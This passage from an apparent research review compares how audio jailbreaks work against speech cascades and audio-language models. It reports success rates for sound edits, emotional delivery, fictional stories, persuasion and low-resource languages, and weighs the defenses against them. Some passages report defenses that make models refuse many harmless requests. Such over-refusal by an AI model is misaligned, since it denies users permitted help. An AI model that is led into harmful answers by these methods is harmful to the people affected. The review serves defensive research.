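The defensive prompt worked far better than VoiceShield, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The results varied a lot between models. On MiDashengLM-7B, the prompt cut the success of the style search from 60% to 23% and raised the benign refusal rate only from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut success from 55% to 1%, but benign refusals rose from 6% to 53%. On MOSS-Audio-4B, the style search succeeded more often with the prompt (22%) than without it (12%). Feng and colleagues measured benign refusals only on plain speech, so we can't tell how often models with these defenses would refuse a harmless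 request from someone who sounds angry or is on a noisy street.

The search over signal edits kept the English words, but the style search used ten languages and translated the request to match. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those were the plain versions. An accurate recognizer would therefore produce many different transcripts from the style search, so the 45.8% overstates what a change of voice alone can do.

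The results for individual models point the same way. Five of the ten models gave harmful answers to at most 2% of plain spoken requests. On three of those five, the signal edits achieved almost nothing:

| Model | Plain speech | Signal edits | Speaking style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% |

The style search must have made some effective change that the signal edits did not, but it varied language, accent, emotion, age and gender together, so we can't tell which one mattered. If language mattered, a cascade's text model would still have to refuse the request in French or Japanese.

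Accent alone seems to have a small effect. In *JALMBench* (2025), Peng, Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests in several English accents. The average success rate was 22.1% in the standard American voice, 22.1% in a British accent, 23.8% in an Australian one and 24.5% in an Indian one. The effect was larger for some models. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% with each of the other accents, while SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% with the British one.

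When Peng and colleagues ran Best-of-N on the same 12 models with 600 variants per request, the average success rate was 54.2%. A safety classifier that checked the models' answers cut it to 37.8%, and the best of three defensive prompts cut it to 30.2%.

### Changed sound and repeated tries

An attacker who tries many recordings can succeed because a change of sound makes a harmful answer more likely, or simply because they keep asking. If the transcript stays the same, a cascade removes any benefit from the change of sound, but the attacker can still ask again.

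Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get hundreds of refusals and then a harmful answer. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If a text model refuses a request 99.9% of the time (p = 0.001), the chance that it complies at least once in N = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, even if the recognizer never makes a mistake.

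With 7,200 tries, the same formula gives 99.9%, well above what Hughes and colleagues observed. The formula assumes that all requests are equally hard, but in practice some almost never work. They found that the share of requests with at least one success, S, roughly followed

$$-\log S = aN^{-b},$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks and S climbs toward 1, but slowly. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the audio results at 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

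Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered recording 500 times to measure how much the changes to the sound contributed. At 500 tries, Best-of-N succeeded three times as often as this plain repetition on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repetition alone would have produced about a third of the successes on GPT-4o and a fifth of those on Gemini. Transcription could remove the rest, which came from the changes to the sound.

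The same test with typed requests is a better guide for a cascade, because its text model receives only text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, sending the unaltered typed request 500 times worked for about 7% of requests, while sending it once never worked. The paper's figures imply rates of about 2.5% and 19% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the paper is inconsistent about which rate belongs to which model. These failures would remain even if every variant produced the same transcript.

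A cascade's developer can reduce jailbreaks that succeed only through repeated attempts by setting the text model to always pick its most likely next word. The same transcript then gets nearly the same answer each time. With this setting, Hughes and colleagues gained almost nothing by repeating a typed request, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The setting helps an audio-language model less, because every variant of the recording is a new input and can still lead to a different answer. Feng and colleagues used the setting on all ten of their models. In their signal search, the unedited recording alone worked on 7.1% of requests, and the full search of 20 versions, including that recording, worked on 22.3%. Because of the setting, almost all of this rise comes from changes of sound, which a cascade ought to prevent.

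Limiting the number of tries also helps. With p = 0.001, an attacker limited to 20 tries succeeds about 2% of the time. This limit is easier to enforce in a cascade because hundreds of different recordings turn into the same line of text. The system can count how often a user has sent that line, or store its refusal and reuse it.

Attackers can also raise p by adding words. Hughes and colleagues put a spoken jailbreak text before each request and then applied Best-of-N to the whole recording. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this raised the success rate from 59% to 87%, and the combined attack needed 31 variants to match Best-of-N alone with 6,000. A correct transcript would keep the added words, so transcription would remove only part of this attack's advantage.

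### How well the recognizer keeps up

All of this assumes that the transcript stays the same when the sound changes, and for mild edits it mostly does. Feng and colleagues transcribed 160 of their edited recordings with Whisper-large-v3 and found an average word error rate of 1.9%, with 95% of the recordings at 10% or lower. The original requests average about 14 words, so if errors were independent, about 77% of the transcripts would have no errors and most of the others would have one wrong word.

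In the main experiment, they also replaced the original recording whenever any of its edited versions had a word error rate above 25%. The 22.3% success rate therefore comes from recordings Whisper could transcribe fairly well. A cascade's text model would have received nearly the same sentence 20 times, but the study didn't include a cascade to test whether it would have refused.

That study changed the speed of speech by at most a quarter, whereas Best-of-N could slow it to about a third of normal or triple it. A recognizer will make more mistakes on such recordings, especially when they are also noisy and unnaturally high-pitched or low-pitched. In Olivier and Raj's tests with only random noise added, as loud as the speech, the smallest multilingual Whisper model made almost three times as many errors as the largest. A developer who picks a small recognizer to save time or money could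 therefore lose much of the protection.

Feng and colleagues' check of the style search shows that a recognizer can also fail badly on a few recordings while doing well on the rest. For Italian, 36 of 40 recordings had an error rate of 30% or less, but the average was 29.2%. For the average to be that high, one or two transcripts must have contained many words that nobody said. The synthesizer may have caused this, since it sometimes produced oddly long recordings.

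Occasional errors matter more when an attacker can search for them by trying many variants. If a recognizer gets 5% of variants wrong, a set of 100 variants will include at least one wrong transcript more than 99% of the time. The bound on harm from the first section applies to a single recording, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who sends hundreds.

Still, a wrong transcript helps the attacker only if the text model gives a harmful answer to it. Text models can be sensitive to small changes in wording or spelling. Hughes and colleagues' typed version of Best-of-N scrambled letters and capitals, and succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, given up to 10,000 tries per request. A speech recognizer rarely produces such text. It mostly replaces ordinary words with other ordinary words, which gives the attacker less variety to work with. A few of those mistakes could make a harmful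 request look harmless, but a text model that misses the harmful meaning will often misunderstand what the attacker wants to know.

### Emotion with the words held fixed

The studies so far mix emotion with other changes. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, tested it more directly by keeping the words fixed and changing the delivery. They had a synthesizer read 100 harmful requests in six ways, then removed five requests, three of them because a transcript differed from the intended words by 5% or more. Qwen2-Audio got one try at each recording:

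| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panic | 38 | 40.0% |
| Anger | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whisper | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Repeated sampling can't explain the jump from 4 to 38, because each delivery had only one try. The commanding version used a different synthetic voice, but the other five deliveries still worked on 40 requests. The effect also occurred with human speakers. When three people read 20 of the requests in a panicked voice, 25 of the 60 recordings got harmful answers. GPT-4o was more resistant, with 15 successes out of 95 (about 16%) across all six deliveries, compared with about 2% for neutral speech.

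These effects are much larger than those found by Hughes and colleagues, where emotional and accented voices raised the success rate on the Gemini 1.5 models by at most 5 percentage points. Qian and Li also report a success rate of 21.2% on Gemini 2.0 Flash across the six deliveries, compared with 2.3% to 3.4% for typed or neutral spoken requests, so greater sensitivity to emotion in Qwen2-Audio may not fully explain the difference. The difference could come from the synthesizers, since panic that sounds more convincing may have a larger effect. Qian and Li did not release their recordings or code because of the risk of misuse, which makes the result harder to check.

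A plain transcript should remove nearly all of this effect, so attacks on a cascade should succeed about as often as typed requests. When Qian and Li typed the same requests to Qwen2-Audio, it gave harmful answers to 4 of the 95, the same number as for neutral speech. On GPT-4o, the typed requests succeeded 1.5% of the time. Six tries might add a few successes against a cascade, and a different text model could be more or less cautious than Qwen2-Audio.

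An attacker can put the emotion into the words instead of the voice. Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative wording to the requests and had the synthesizer read them in a flat voice. Such wording would remain in a transcript, but it succeeded on only 11 of the 95 requests, compared with 44 for emotional delivery. Using both succeeded on 48, so the wording added little once the voice was emotional.

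Some information about how words were spoken can still reach the text model. A recognizer may add an exclamation mark, and some products label sounds or moods in the transcript. A label such as "[screaming]" would give the attacker back some influence over the text model, but leaving such labels out can lose meaning that honest users convey by voice. "I didn't say *he* took the money" and "I didn't say he took the *money*" mean different things but have the same plain transcript, and a frightened caller's request for first aid looks the same as a student's.

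Qian and Li also tested several defenses that let Qwen2-Audio keep the recording. They present these as pilot results:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Harmless emotional recordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | not given |
| Adding noise to the recording | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Immune, adapted to audio | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| SmoothGuard, adapted to audio | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Pro-Guard-Lite | 6.3% | 2.8% |
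| Pro-Guard-Full | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Qian and Li designed Pro-Guard, which combines signs of risk in the text, the delivery and the model's response. Its results are probably too favorable, because Qian and Li tuned it to a single setting and Pro-Guard-Lite uses a safety classifier that was also one of the three judges. When attackers adapted to Pro-Guard, their success rate rose to the low teens. The comparison doesn't include a cascade, but the 4.2% success rate for typed requests suggests that discarding the sound could do about as well as Pro-Guard against changes in delivery.

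## Stories and persuasion, which a correct transcript preserves

A speaker can also put the jailbreak into the words and say them in an ordinary voice. They might present the request as part of a story, claim a professional reason for it, or argue that answering would do some good. The argument that transcription can't help against this is short:

1. A defense that rewrites the input is useful only if the model can still tell what the user wants, so it has to keep the meaning of the message.
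2. Some jailbreaks work through the meaning of the message.
3. A useful defense of this kind therefore passes those jailbreaks on to the model.

A correct transcript keeps every word of a jailbreak, including its story. In the bound from the first section, t is then the jailbreak, so the term P(harm | t) remains even with a perfect recognizer, and it may be high.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, give a more general version that also covers audio-language models. They compare the internal numbers that a model produces for typed and spoken versions of the same jailbreaks. If the two sets of numbers differ by at most δ (measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions), then

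$$\left| P_{\text{audio}}(\text{harm}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{harm}) \right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

In a cascade with a perfect recognizer, δ is zero, so a spoken jailbreak works exactly as often as the same jailbreak typed. For persuasive prompts on the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, δ was estimated at 0.02, which limits the difference between typed and spoken harmfulness scores to 0.10. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.84 when the prompts were typed and 0.75 when they were spoken, a difference of 0.09. For ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that relies on elaborate formatting, δ was 3.33, and the bound gives no information when δ is above 2. ReNeLLM's score fell from 0.62 typed to 0.36 spoken, probably because much of the formatting was lost in speech.

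### Removing the story on purpose

The first premise is the weak one, because a model needs the user's request but may not need the story around it. A cascade could rewrite the transcript without the story before passing it to the text model.

Paraphrasing alone is unlikely to stop a persuasive story. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about manipulating a model's personality, describes a filter that rewords an input but keeps its intent. Such a filter could break a jailbreak that depends on exact words, such as GCG's suffixes, but a persuasive story is usually still persuasive in other words. Attackers reword their own prompts for this reason. *From Prompt to Perturbation* describes an attack that tries several ways of rewriting a prompt. Rephrasing that kept the meaning made up 39% to 50% of the successful rewrites, depending on the system.

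Summarizing removes more. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) describes a summarizer trained to reduce persuasive prompts to plain requests. It also countered all 77 jailbreak templates in a further test, although its training had covered only persuasion. If q is the plain request and g is the summarizer, the reasoning is the same as for a recognizer:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid t) \le P(\text{harm} \mid q) + P(g(t) \neq q).$$

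The summarizer has to find the plain request, and the text model has to refuse it. Finding the request is harder to guarantee than the test suggests, because nobody wrote the test's templates to fool this summarizer. A summarizer is usually a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker could try to persuade it too.

Summaries can also harm honest users. The same paper warns that a summarizer trained only on adversarial examples would turn harmless inputs into harmful requests. Even a well-trained summarizer would drop context that changes the right answer. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar gets past a lock, the summary might be "how to get past a lock". The text model could then refuse or give instructions instead of writing the scene.

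*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) uses a language model to identify the tactics in a prompt, such as translation or encryption, and describe them in general terms without the specific harmful action. This could help a guard recognize a known tactic in new wording, but the text model couldn't use such a description to answer an honest user.

The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A defense can remove a story only by separating the parts of a message that matter from those that don't, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Transcription doesn't separate them, so on its own it leaves the story in place.

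### VoiceJailbreak and what has happened since

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, made an early test of spoken stories. Their attack, VoiceJailbreak, gives the model a fictional setting and a character to play, then presents the forbidden question as part of the plot. They played synthetic speech from a laptop to the ChatGPT app on a phone and labeled the answers by hand. The test had 30 questions, five for each of six forbidden topics:

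| What they played to GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The plain question | 23.3% |
| The question with a well-known text jailbreak | 3.3% |
| VoiceJailbreak, average of three stories | 77.8% |

The paper's headline comparison is the rise from 3.3% with text jailbreaks to 77.8% with VoiceJailbreak, but the plain question, asked without a jailbreak, is a better baseline. The text jailbreaks did badly for reasons that have little to do with stories. They took 171 seconds to read aloud on average, compared with about eight for VoiceJailbreak's prompts, and the app sometimes started answering during a pause. The app also refused most of them even when the question was a simple sum, which suggests that OpenAI had a safeguard that detected known jailbreaks.

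Shen and colleagues also removed parts of one story, changing only its wording. The plot alone succeeded on 30.0% of questions, the setting and plot on 46.7%, and the full story on 73.3%. Three synthetic voices gave identical success rates on the plain questions, so there is no sign that the voice mattered.

A correct transcript would probably have preserved almost the whole effect, and the app may have used one. Shen and colleagues describe the voice mode they tested as end-to-end, but *From Prompt to Perturbation* lists it as a cascade. If it is a cascade, the 77.8% directly measures stories getting through transcription.

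These particular stories now work much less well. Chen, Yu and colleagues tried VoiceJailbreak on a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model and found almost no effect. The answers had an average harmfulness score of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for plain spoken requests. On Qwen3-Omni, the score was 0.11. These scores measure how harmful the answers were, so we can't compare them directly with the 77.8% success rate.

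Other kinds of persuasion still worked on the same models. When a synthetic voice read out persuasive prompts made with the method from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.74 and Qwen3-Omni's scored 0.82, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 for the typed versions. Across all five models, the average fell from 0.82 for typed prompts to 0.70 for spoken ones, mostly because of InteractiveOmni. Without that model, the averages were 0.82 and 0.78.

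An attacker who can only speak to a system can prepare the words on another one. Chen, Yu and colleagues took persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and read them aloud to the other four models, where they scored 0.71 on average and 0.81 on GPT-4o. In the AdvWave-P experiments, optimized noise transferred poorly between audio-language models, but a persuasive argument seems to work on many models. An attacker targeting a cascade therefore doesn't need to know which text model is behind the recognizer.

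### How much of the effect is in the voice

Stories also worked on the ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as role-play or fiction, and the attack success rate rose from 7.1% for plain speech to 37.6%. Unlike the search over speaking styles, this attack used only one recording per request, and it was about six times faster to prepare and run.

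The guard VoiceShield cut the success rate of the stories to 16.2%, although it had barely affected the search over speaking styles. The defensive prompt cut the stories' success rate to 9.7%.

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, combined stories with persuasive delivery. They took DeepInception, the jailbreak that sets a request inside nested fictional scenes, and had a synthesizer read it in five styles, such as authoritative or friendly. These are the attack success rates on 520 requests from AdvBench:

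| How the model received the prompt | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 44.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Neutral voice | 48.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Most successful style | 57.9% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

The paper attributes the last row's figures to the authoritative style, but in its detailed results they match the best of the five styles for each model. Those results also give lower rates for the neutral voice on Gemini (84.0%) and Qwen2.5-Omni (56.2%), so the effect of delivery on these two models is uncertain. The comparison between typed and styled prompts doesn't depend on the neutral figures.

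Transcription would remove the styled voice and leave the wording. If a cascade's text model responded as these models did to typed prompts, the attack success rate would fall from 57.9% to 44.4% on GPT-4o and from 88.7% to 86.1% on Gemini. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it would rise to 98.8%. Yu and colleagues found that only 13% of the failed spoken attempts on that model were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early or repeated itself, so a cascade that avoided these failures on the same story could give more harmful answers.

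The 98.3% figure for Gemini in the paper's abstract comes from a second attack, which repeatedly rewords a request and is based on a version of AdvWave that doesn't optimize noise. The rewording achieved 89.6% with ordinary delivery, so the styled voice added less than 9 points.

Without a story, delivery made little difference in Yu and colleagues' tests. When the synthesizer read bare requests in an urgent voice, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. Qian and Li found a much larger effect on Qwen2-Audio, where a panicked voice alone raised success from 4.2% to 40.0%. The models and synthesizers differ, so we can't give one figure for how much of an audio jailbreak's success comes from the voice. A developer would have to measure it on each system by comparing typed, neutral and styled versions of the same words.

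### One attack on both designs

*From Prompt to Perturbation* compares cascades and audio-language models under the same attack. An earlier section covered its results for changes to the sound alone. The full attack also wraps the harmful request in fiction, places it among harmless questions, and keeps revising both the words and the sound according to what has worked. The researchers then tried the best version of each of the 21 requests 25 times. The results by design were:

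| System | Design | Jailbreak without rewording or sound changes | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Qwen2-7B | Cascade | 30.7% | 83.4% |
| DuplexCascade | Cascade | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio-language model | 28.1% | 88.3% |
| SALMONN | Audio-language model | 35.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | Commercial service | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Commercial service | 13.6% | 80.7% |

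The full attack succeeded an average of 81.2% of the time against the two cascades and 81.8% against the other four systems. Similar rates are expected for an attack that works mainly through its words, since a correct transcript preserves them. The attack still succeeded about 78% of the time against Whisper and Qwen2-7B when it was played on a phone and recorded by a laptop 1.5 meters away. Playing and re-recording audio can ruin a delicate noise pattern, but people and speech recognizers could presumably still make out the story.

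The table doesn't show how much the noise contributed, because the first column of figures lacks both the sound changes and the repeated rewording. On the cascades, most of the gain probably came from rewording, since Whisper transcribes accurately through noise this faint. The gain was smaller on the cascades (39 points on average) than on the other systems (57 points), which may be because the sound changes help only against models that receive the audio. But DuplexCascade started much higher than the rest, and 21 requests are too few to confirm that explanation.

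The paper also concludes that cascades take more rounds of revision to break, but its data give little support for this. SALMONN, an audio-language model, took 5.2 rounds on average, the same as DuplexCascade and more than the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2-7B (4.2). For each of the 21 requests, the Whisper cascade also took exactly one more round than Qwen2-Audio, and DuplexCascade took exactly two more. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, which is a reason to treat the paper's other figures with caution too.

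If the success rates are roughly right, a cascade gives no meaningful protection against an attacker who can keep rewording a request. The rates may not apply to all cascades, because Qwen2-7B is a small, older text model, and a developer can replace the text model without changing the recognizer. The choice of text model can affect whether a request is refused. In one pair of examples from *Automating Deception* (2025), GPT-4o Mini told a supposed researcher how petty crimes are committed, while Claude 3 Haiku refused a similar request.

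### What a developer can do with the text

The result that δ is zero in a perfect cascade also applies to refusals. A text model that refuses a typed story also refuses it when someone says it aloud, in any voice. A developer can therefore test the model with typed jailbreaks, which are easier to produce than recordings, and expect the results to hold for speech as long as the transcripts are correct. Under the same condition, training the model to recognize a harmful request inside a typed story also works for spoken ones.

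A classifier can also check the transcript before the text model answers, but it has to assess what the words mean. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) notes that filters for improbable text catch unreadable jailbreaks fairly easily, while persuasive prompts read like normal language. It also finds that different kinds of persuasion work on different models, so a prompt that persuades the answering model may fail on a classifier built on another model.

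The classifier should read the whole conversation. VoiceJailbreak worked better when Shen and colleagues set up the story in one turn and asked the question in the next (73.3%) than when they put both in one turn (60.0%). *Automating Deception* also reports that its typed attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often when the models were given the earlier turns. In a cascade, the earlier turns are already text, so they are easy to include.

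Transcripts also make it easier to learn from attacks. If a story gets a harmful answer, a developer can find it in the logs, search for similar wording from other users and add variations of it to the model's safety training. With recordings alone, someone would first have to listen to them or transcribe them. Transcripts help in this way only after someone notices an attack, and the persuasive prompts that still worked on GPT-4o in 2025 show how easily an attacker can switch to another story.

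A classifier or log can't show whether a stated reason is true. An honest criminologist and someone pretending to be one can say the same sentence and produce the same transcript. Unless the system can check who is asking some other way, the text model has to treat them alike, so the developer must decide which answers would be acceptable for anyone who might say those words.

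## Spoken requests in low-resource languages: transcribe, translate, then answer

A correct transcript is in the same language as the spoken request, and a text model may refuse a question in English but answer it in Telugu. Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other widely written languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 papers in which even Chinese and Arabic were underrepresented by a factor of 5 to 10. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, hardly appeared. A cascade could avoid this problem by translating the transcript into English before passing it to the text model.

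### How much the language matters

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six text models on 200 typed harmful requests in ten languages. Without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of them in English and 50% in Telugu. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 2% and 35.5%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 8% or below in every language.

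Some newer commercial models still have a gap. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared typed requests in English with requests in seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. It counted off-target replies separately, because a model that misunderstands a request may give a harmless answer without refusing.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
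|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

With perfect translation, each model should behave roughly as it does in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 would give far fewer harmful answers, but Grok 4.3 would give more, probably because it would understand more of the requests. The figures for African languages are less certain than the English ones because the automated judge agreed with native speakers less often in the lower-resource languages.

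Translating a plain request into a low-resource language no longer gets past most models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried 47 requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. They contrast this with a 2023 result of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili.

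There is less evidence for speech, and it comes mainly from European languages. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 speech models and found that the developers of only three had reported a safety test in any language besides English. It then tested eight models with harmful requests in five languages, some typed and some recorded by volunteers. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of those in French, German, Italian and Spanish.

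### Languages, accents and echoes

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) changed both the language and the sound of requests. They translated 520 AdvBench requests from English into French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, none of which is a low-resource language. They then used synthetic voices to read the translations to five audio-language models (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o and Ultravox).

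Across all six languages, spoken requests succeeded 1.6 times as often as typed ones (6.2% against 3.9%). The paper's headline claim of 3.1 times is true only for German (12.3% against 3.9%), and in English spoken requests succeeded slightly less often than typed ones.

Echo and reverberation had a much larger effect. The table averages the results over the five models. The word error rates are for Whisper-large-v3 on the same kinds of recordings.

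| Change to the sound | Success, English | Success, other five languages | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7.1% | not given | not given |
| Single echo | 2.5% | 21.1% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Guitar-like resonance | 17.6% | 36.8% | 16.2% | 27.7% |
| Reverberation of a room | 27.7% | 29.9% | 37.7% | 70.0% |
| Reverberation of a railway | 28.4% | 28.4% | 47.6% | 75.9% |

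These averages come from the paper's results for each model, because some of its printed averages are increases instead of success rates. The table leaves out a fifth edit, which imitates whispering. For four of the five models, the Spanish success rates with that edit exactly match those with railway reverberation, probably because of a copying error. A few of the echo results also repeat railway results, but Qwen2-Audio's don't. With echo, its success rate outside English rose from 8% to 24%.

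A cascade should handle the single echo well, because Whisper still transcribed about nine in ten words correctly. If the cascade's text model responded as these models did to typed requests, the jailbreak success rate in the other five languages would fall from 21.1% to about 4.2%. Translating the transcripts into English would lower it only a little further, to 2.4%. For widely spoken European languages, most of the reduction would therefore come from transcription.

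With strong reverberation, Whisper got most non-English words wrong, so a cascade's text model would often receive nonsense. Surprisingly, audio-language models with Whisper-based encoders still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of these requests. The judge may have marked some confused replies as harmful, since Roh and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones only on recordings with an echo.

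The results for accents are harder to interpret. When Roh and colleagues used English voices trained on accents such as Kenyan or Australian, the average success rate was 2.5%. When they used voices built for other languages to read English text, the average was 11.4%, with a high of 19.3% for the Japanese voice. But a voice built for Japanese may mispronounce English in ways that a Japanese speaker of English wouldn't. Savoldi and colleagues tested real speakers and found that a non-native accent had a negligible or statistically insignificant effect on five of eight models.

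Roh and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt with three examples of unsafe questions and good refusals, translated into the language of the recording. They tested it on four models, using German and Italian recordings with the guitar-like resonance. The average attack success rate fell from 43% to 35% in German and from 42% to 33% in Italian. Ultravox improved most, by 17 and 20 percentage points, while MiniCPM-o got slightly worse in both languages. They didn't measure how often the prompt made models refuse harmless requests.

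### A translating front end, step by step

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant in Swahili how to open a neighbor's door without the key. A cascade that translates would process the request in six steps:

1. It detects that the language is Swahili.
2. The recognizer transcribes the speech in Swahili.
3. A translation model turns the transcript into English.
4. A safety classifier reads the English text and can block it.
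5. If the request passes, the text model answers or refuses in English.
6. The translation model turns the reply into Swahili, and a synthesizer reads it aloud.

Let q be any faithful English translation of the request. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the chances that language detection, transcription and translation fail when everything before them has worked, the bound from the first section becomes

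$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid q) + e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

With invented failure rates of 2%, 15% and 10%, and a text model that gives harmful answers to 2% of plain English requests, the bound is the sum of the four, 29%. The true figure would probably be much lower because most garbled requests are harmless, but each added step raises the bound.

If the system detects the wrong language, the recognizer may write words from that language that sound like what the user said. Olivier and Raj showed that attackers can cause this error with optimized noise, but it could also happen by accident between closely related languages such as isiZulu and isiXhosa. Letting the user set the language would avoid many of these mistakes, as long as the user speaks only that language to the assistant.

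Many people mix languages within a sentence, which makes a single language label wrong for part of the recording. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine audio-language models with harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, including requests that mixed two of these languages. On average, the requests succeeded 16.4% of the time in one language, 17.0% when English was mixed with another language and 20.9% when two non-English languages were mixed. The models also gave off-target replies to 16.7% of harmless requests that mixed two non-English languages, up from 4.6% for a single language. A translator could turn mixed speech into ordinary English only if the recognizer had transcribed both languages correctly. Ceccatelli and colleagues measured word error rates only for single-language recordings, which ranged from 2.4% to 7.2%.

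Transcription is probably the weakest step for low-resource languages. The spoken tests by Roh, Savoldi, Ceccatelli and their colleagues covered only European languages, so they don't provide word error rates for Swahili, Yoruba or Telugu. A developer would need to measure those rates before relying on a front end. If a recognizer got 30% of words wrong and the errors were independent, it would transcribe a 12-word request perfectly about once in 70 tries. The translator would otherwise have to work from a faulty transcript, and might produce a fluent English sentence that hides the uncertainty about what the speaker meant.

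Translation adds its own errors. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate typed conversations from English into four African languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on matching runs of words, Afrikaans scored 0.67, Kiswahili 0.52, isiZulu 0.50 and isiXhosa 0.48. Scores for similarity of meaning were higher, from 0.94 for Afrikaans to 0.89 for isiXhosa. BLEU penalizes harmless rewording, and the text went through two translations, so these scores don't measure how often a translator would change what someone is asking for. They do suggest that translation would lose more in isiXhosa than in Afrikaans.

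A translator can also refuse to translate. When Akinode and colleagues built their Yoruba requests, they avoided commercial language models partly because those models often refused to translate sensitive text. In a front end, such refusals would block some harmful requests, but also a crime victim's description of what happened. A dedicated translation model would avoid this and leave the decision about whether to refuse to the classifier and the text model.

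The classifier can lack the context it needs even when the translation is correct. Akinode and colleagues tested a request for instructions on forging results from WAEC or JAMB, two bodies that run examinations in Nigeria. The names stay the same in English, and a classifier trained mostly on American examples may not recognize them. Across the study's tests, models refused requests adapted to African settings least often, so part of the weakness may remain after translation.

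Errors in translating the reply back into the user's language matter mostly for honest users. If the text model gives the correct dose of a medicine in English and the translator changes a number or drops a "not", the user gets bad advice even though the safety check passed. But developers can run a second check on the English reply before it is translated.

### Would translating into English stop jailbreaks?

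No published test seems to have put spoken requests in a low-resource language through a complete front end of this kind. Atil and colleagues didn't test translation as a defense, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect on typed requests. The table shows unsafe answers in English and Telugu, both for plain requests and for requests with a published jailbreak prompt that lists rules to keep the model from refusing.

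| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Telugu | Jailbreak, English | Jailbreak, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 47.5% | 99.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 35.5% | 99.5% | 71.0% |

For plain requests, perfect translation would greatly improve all four open models. With the jailbreak prompt, it would help the first three models in the table and make the last three worse, probably because those three understand the jailbreak better in English. Atil and colleagues also tried a jailbreak written as formal logic, which succeeded at least as often in English as in Telugu on all six models.

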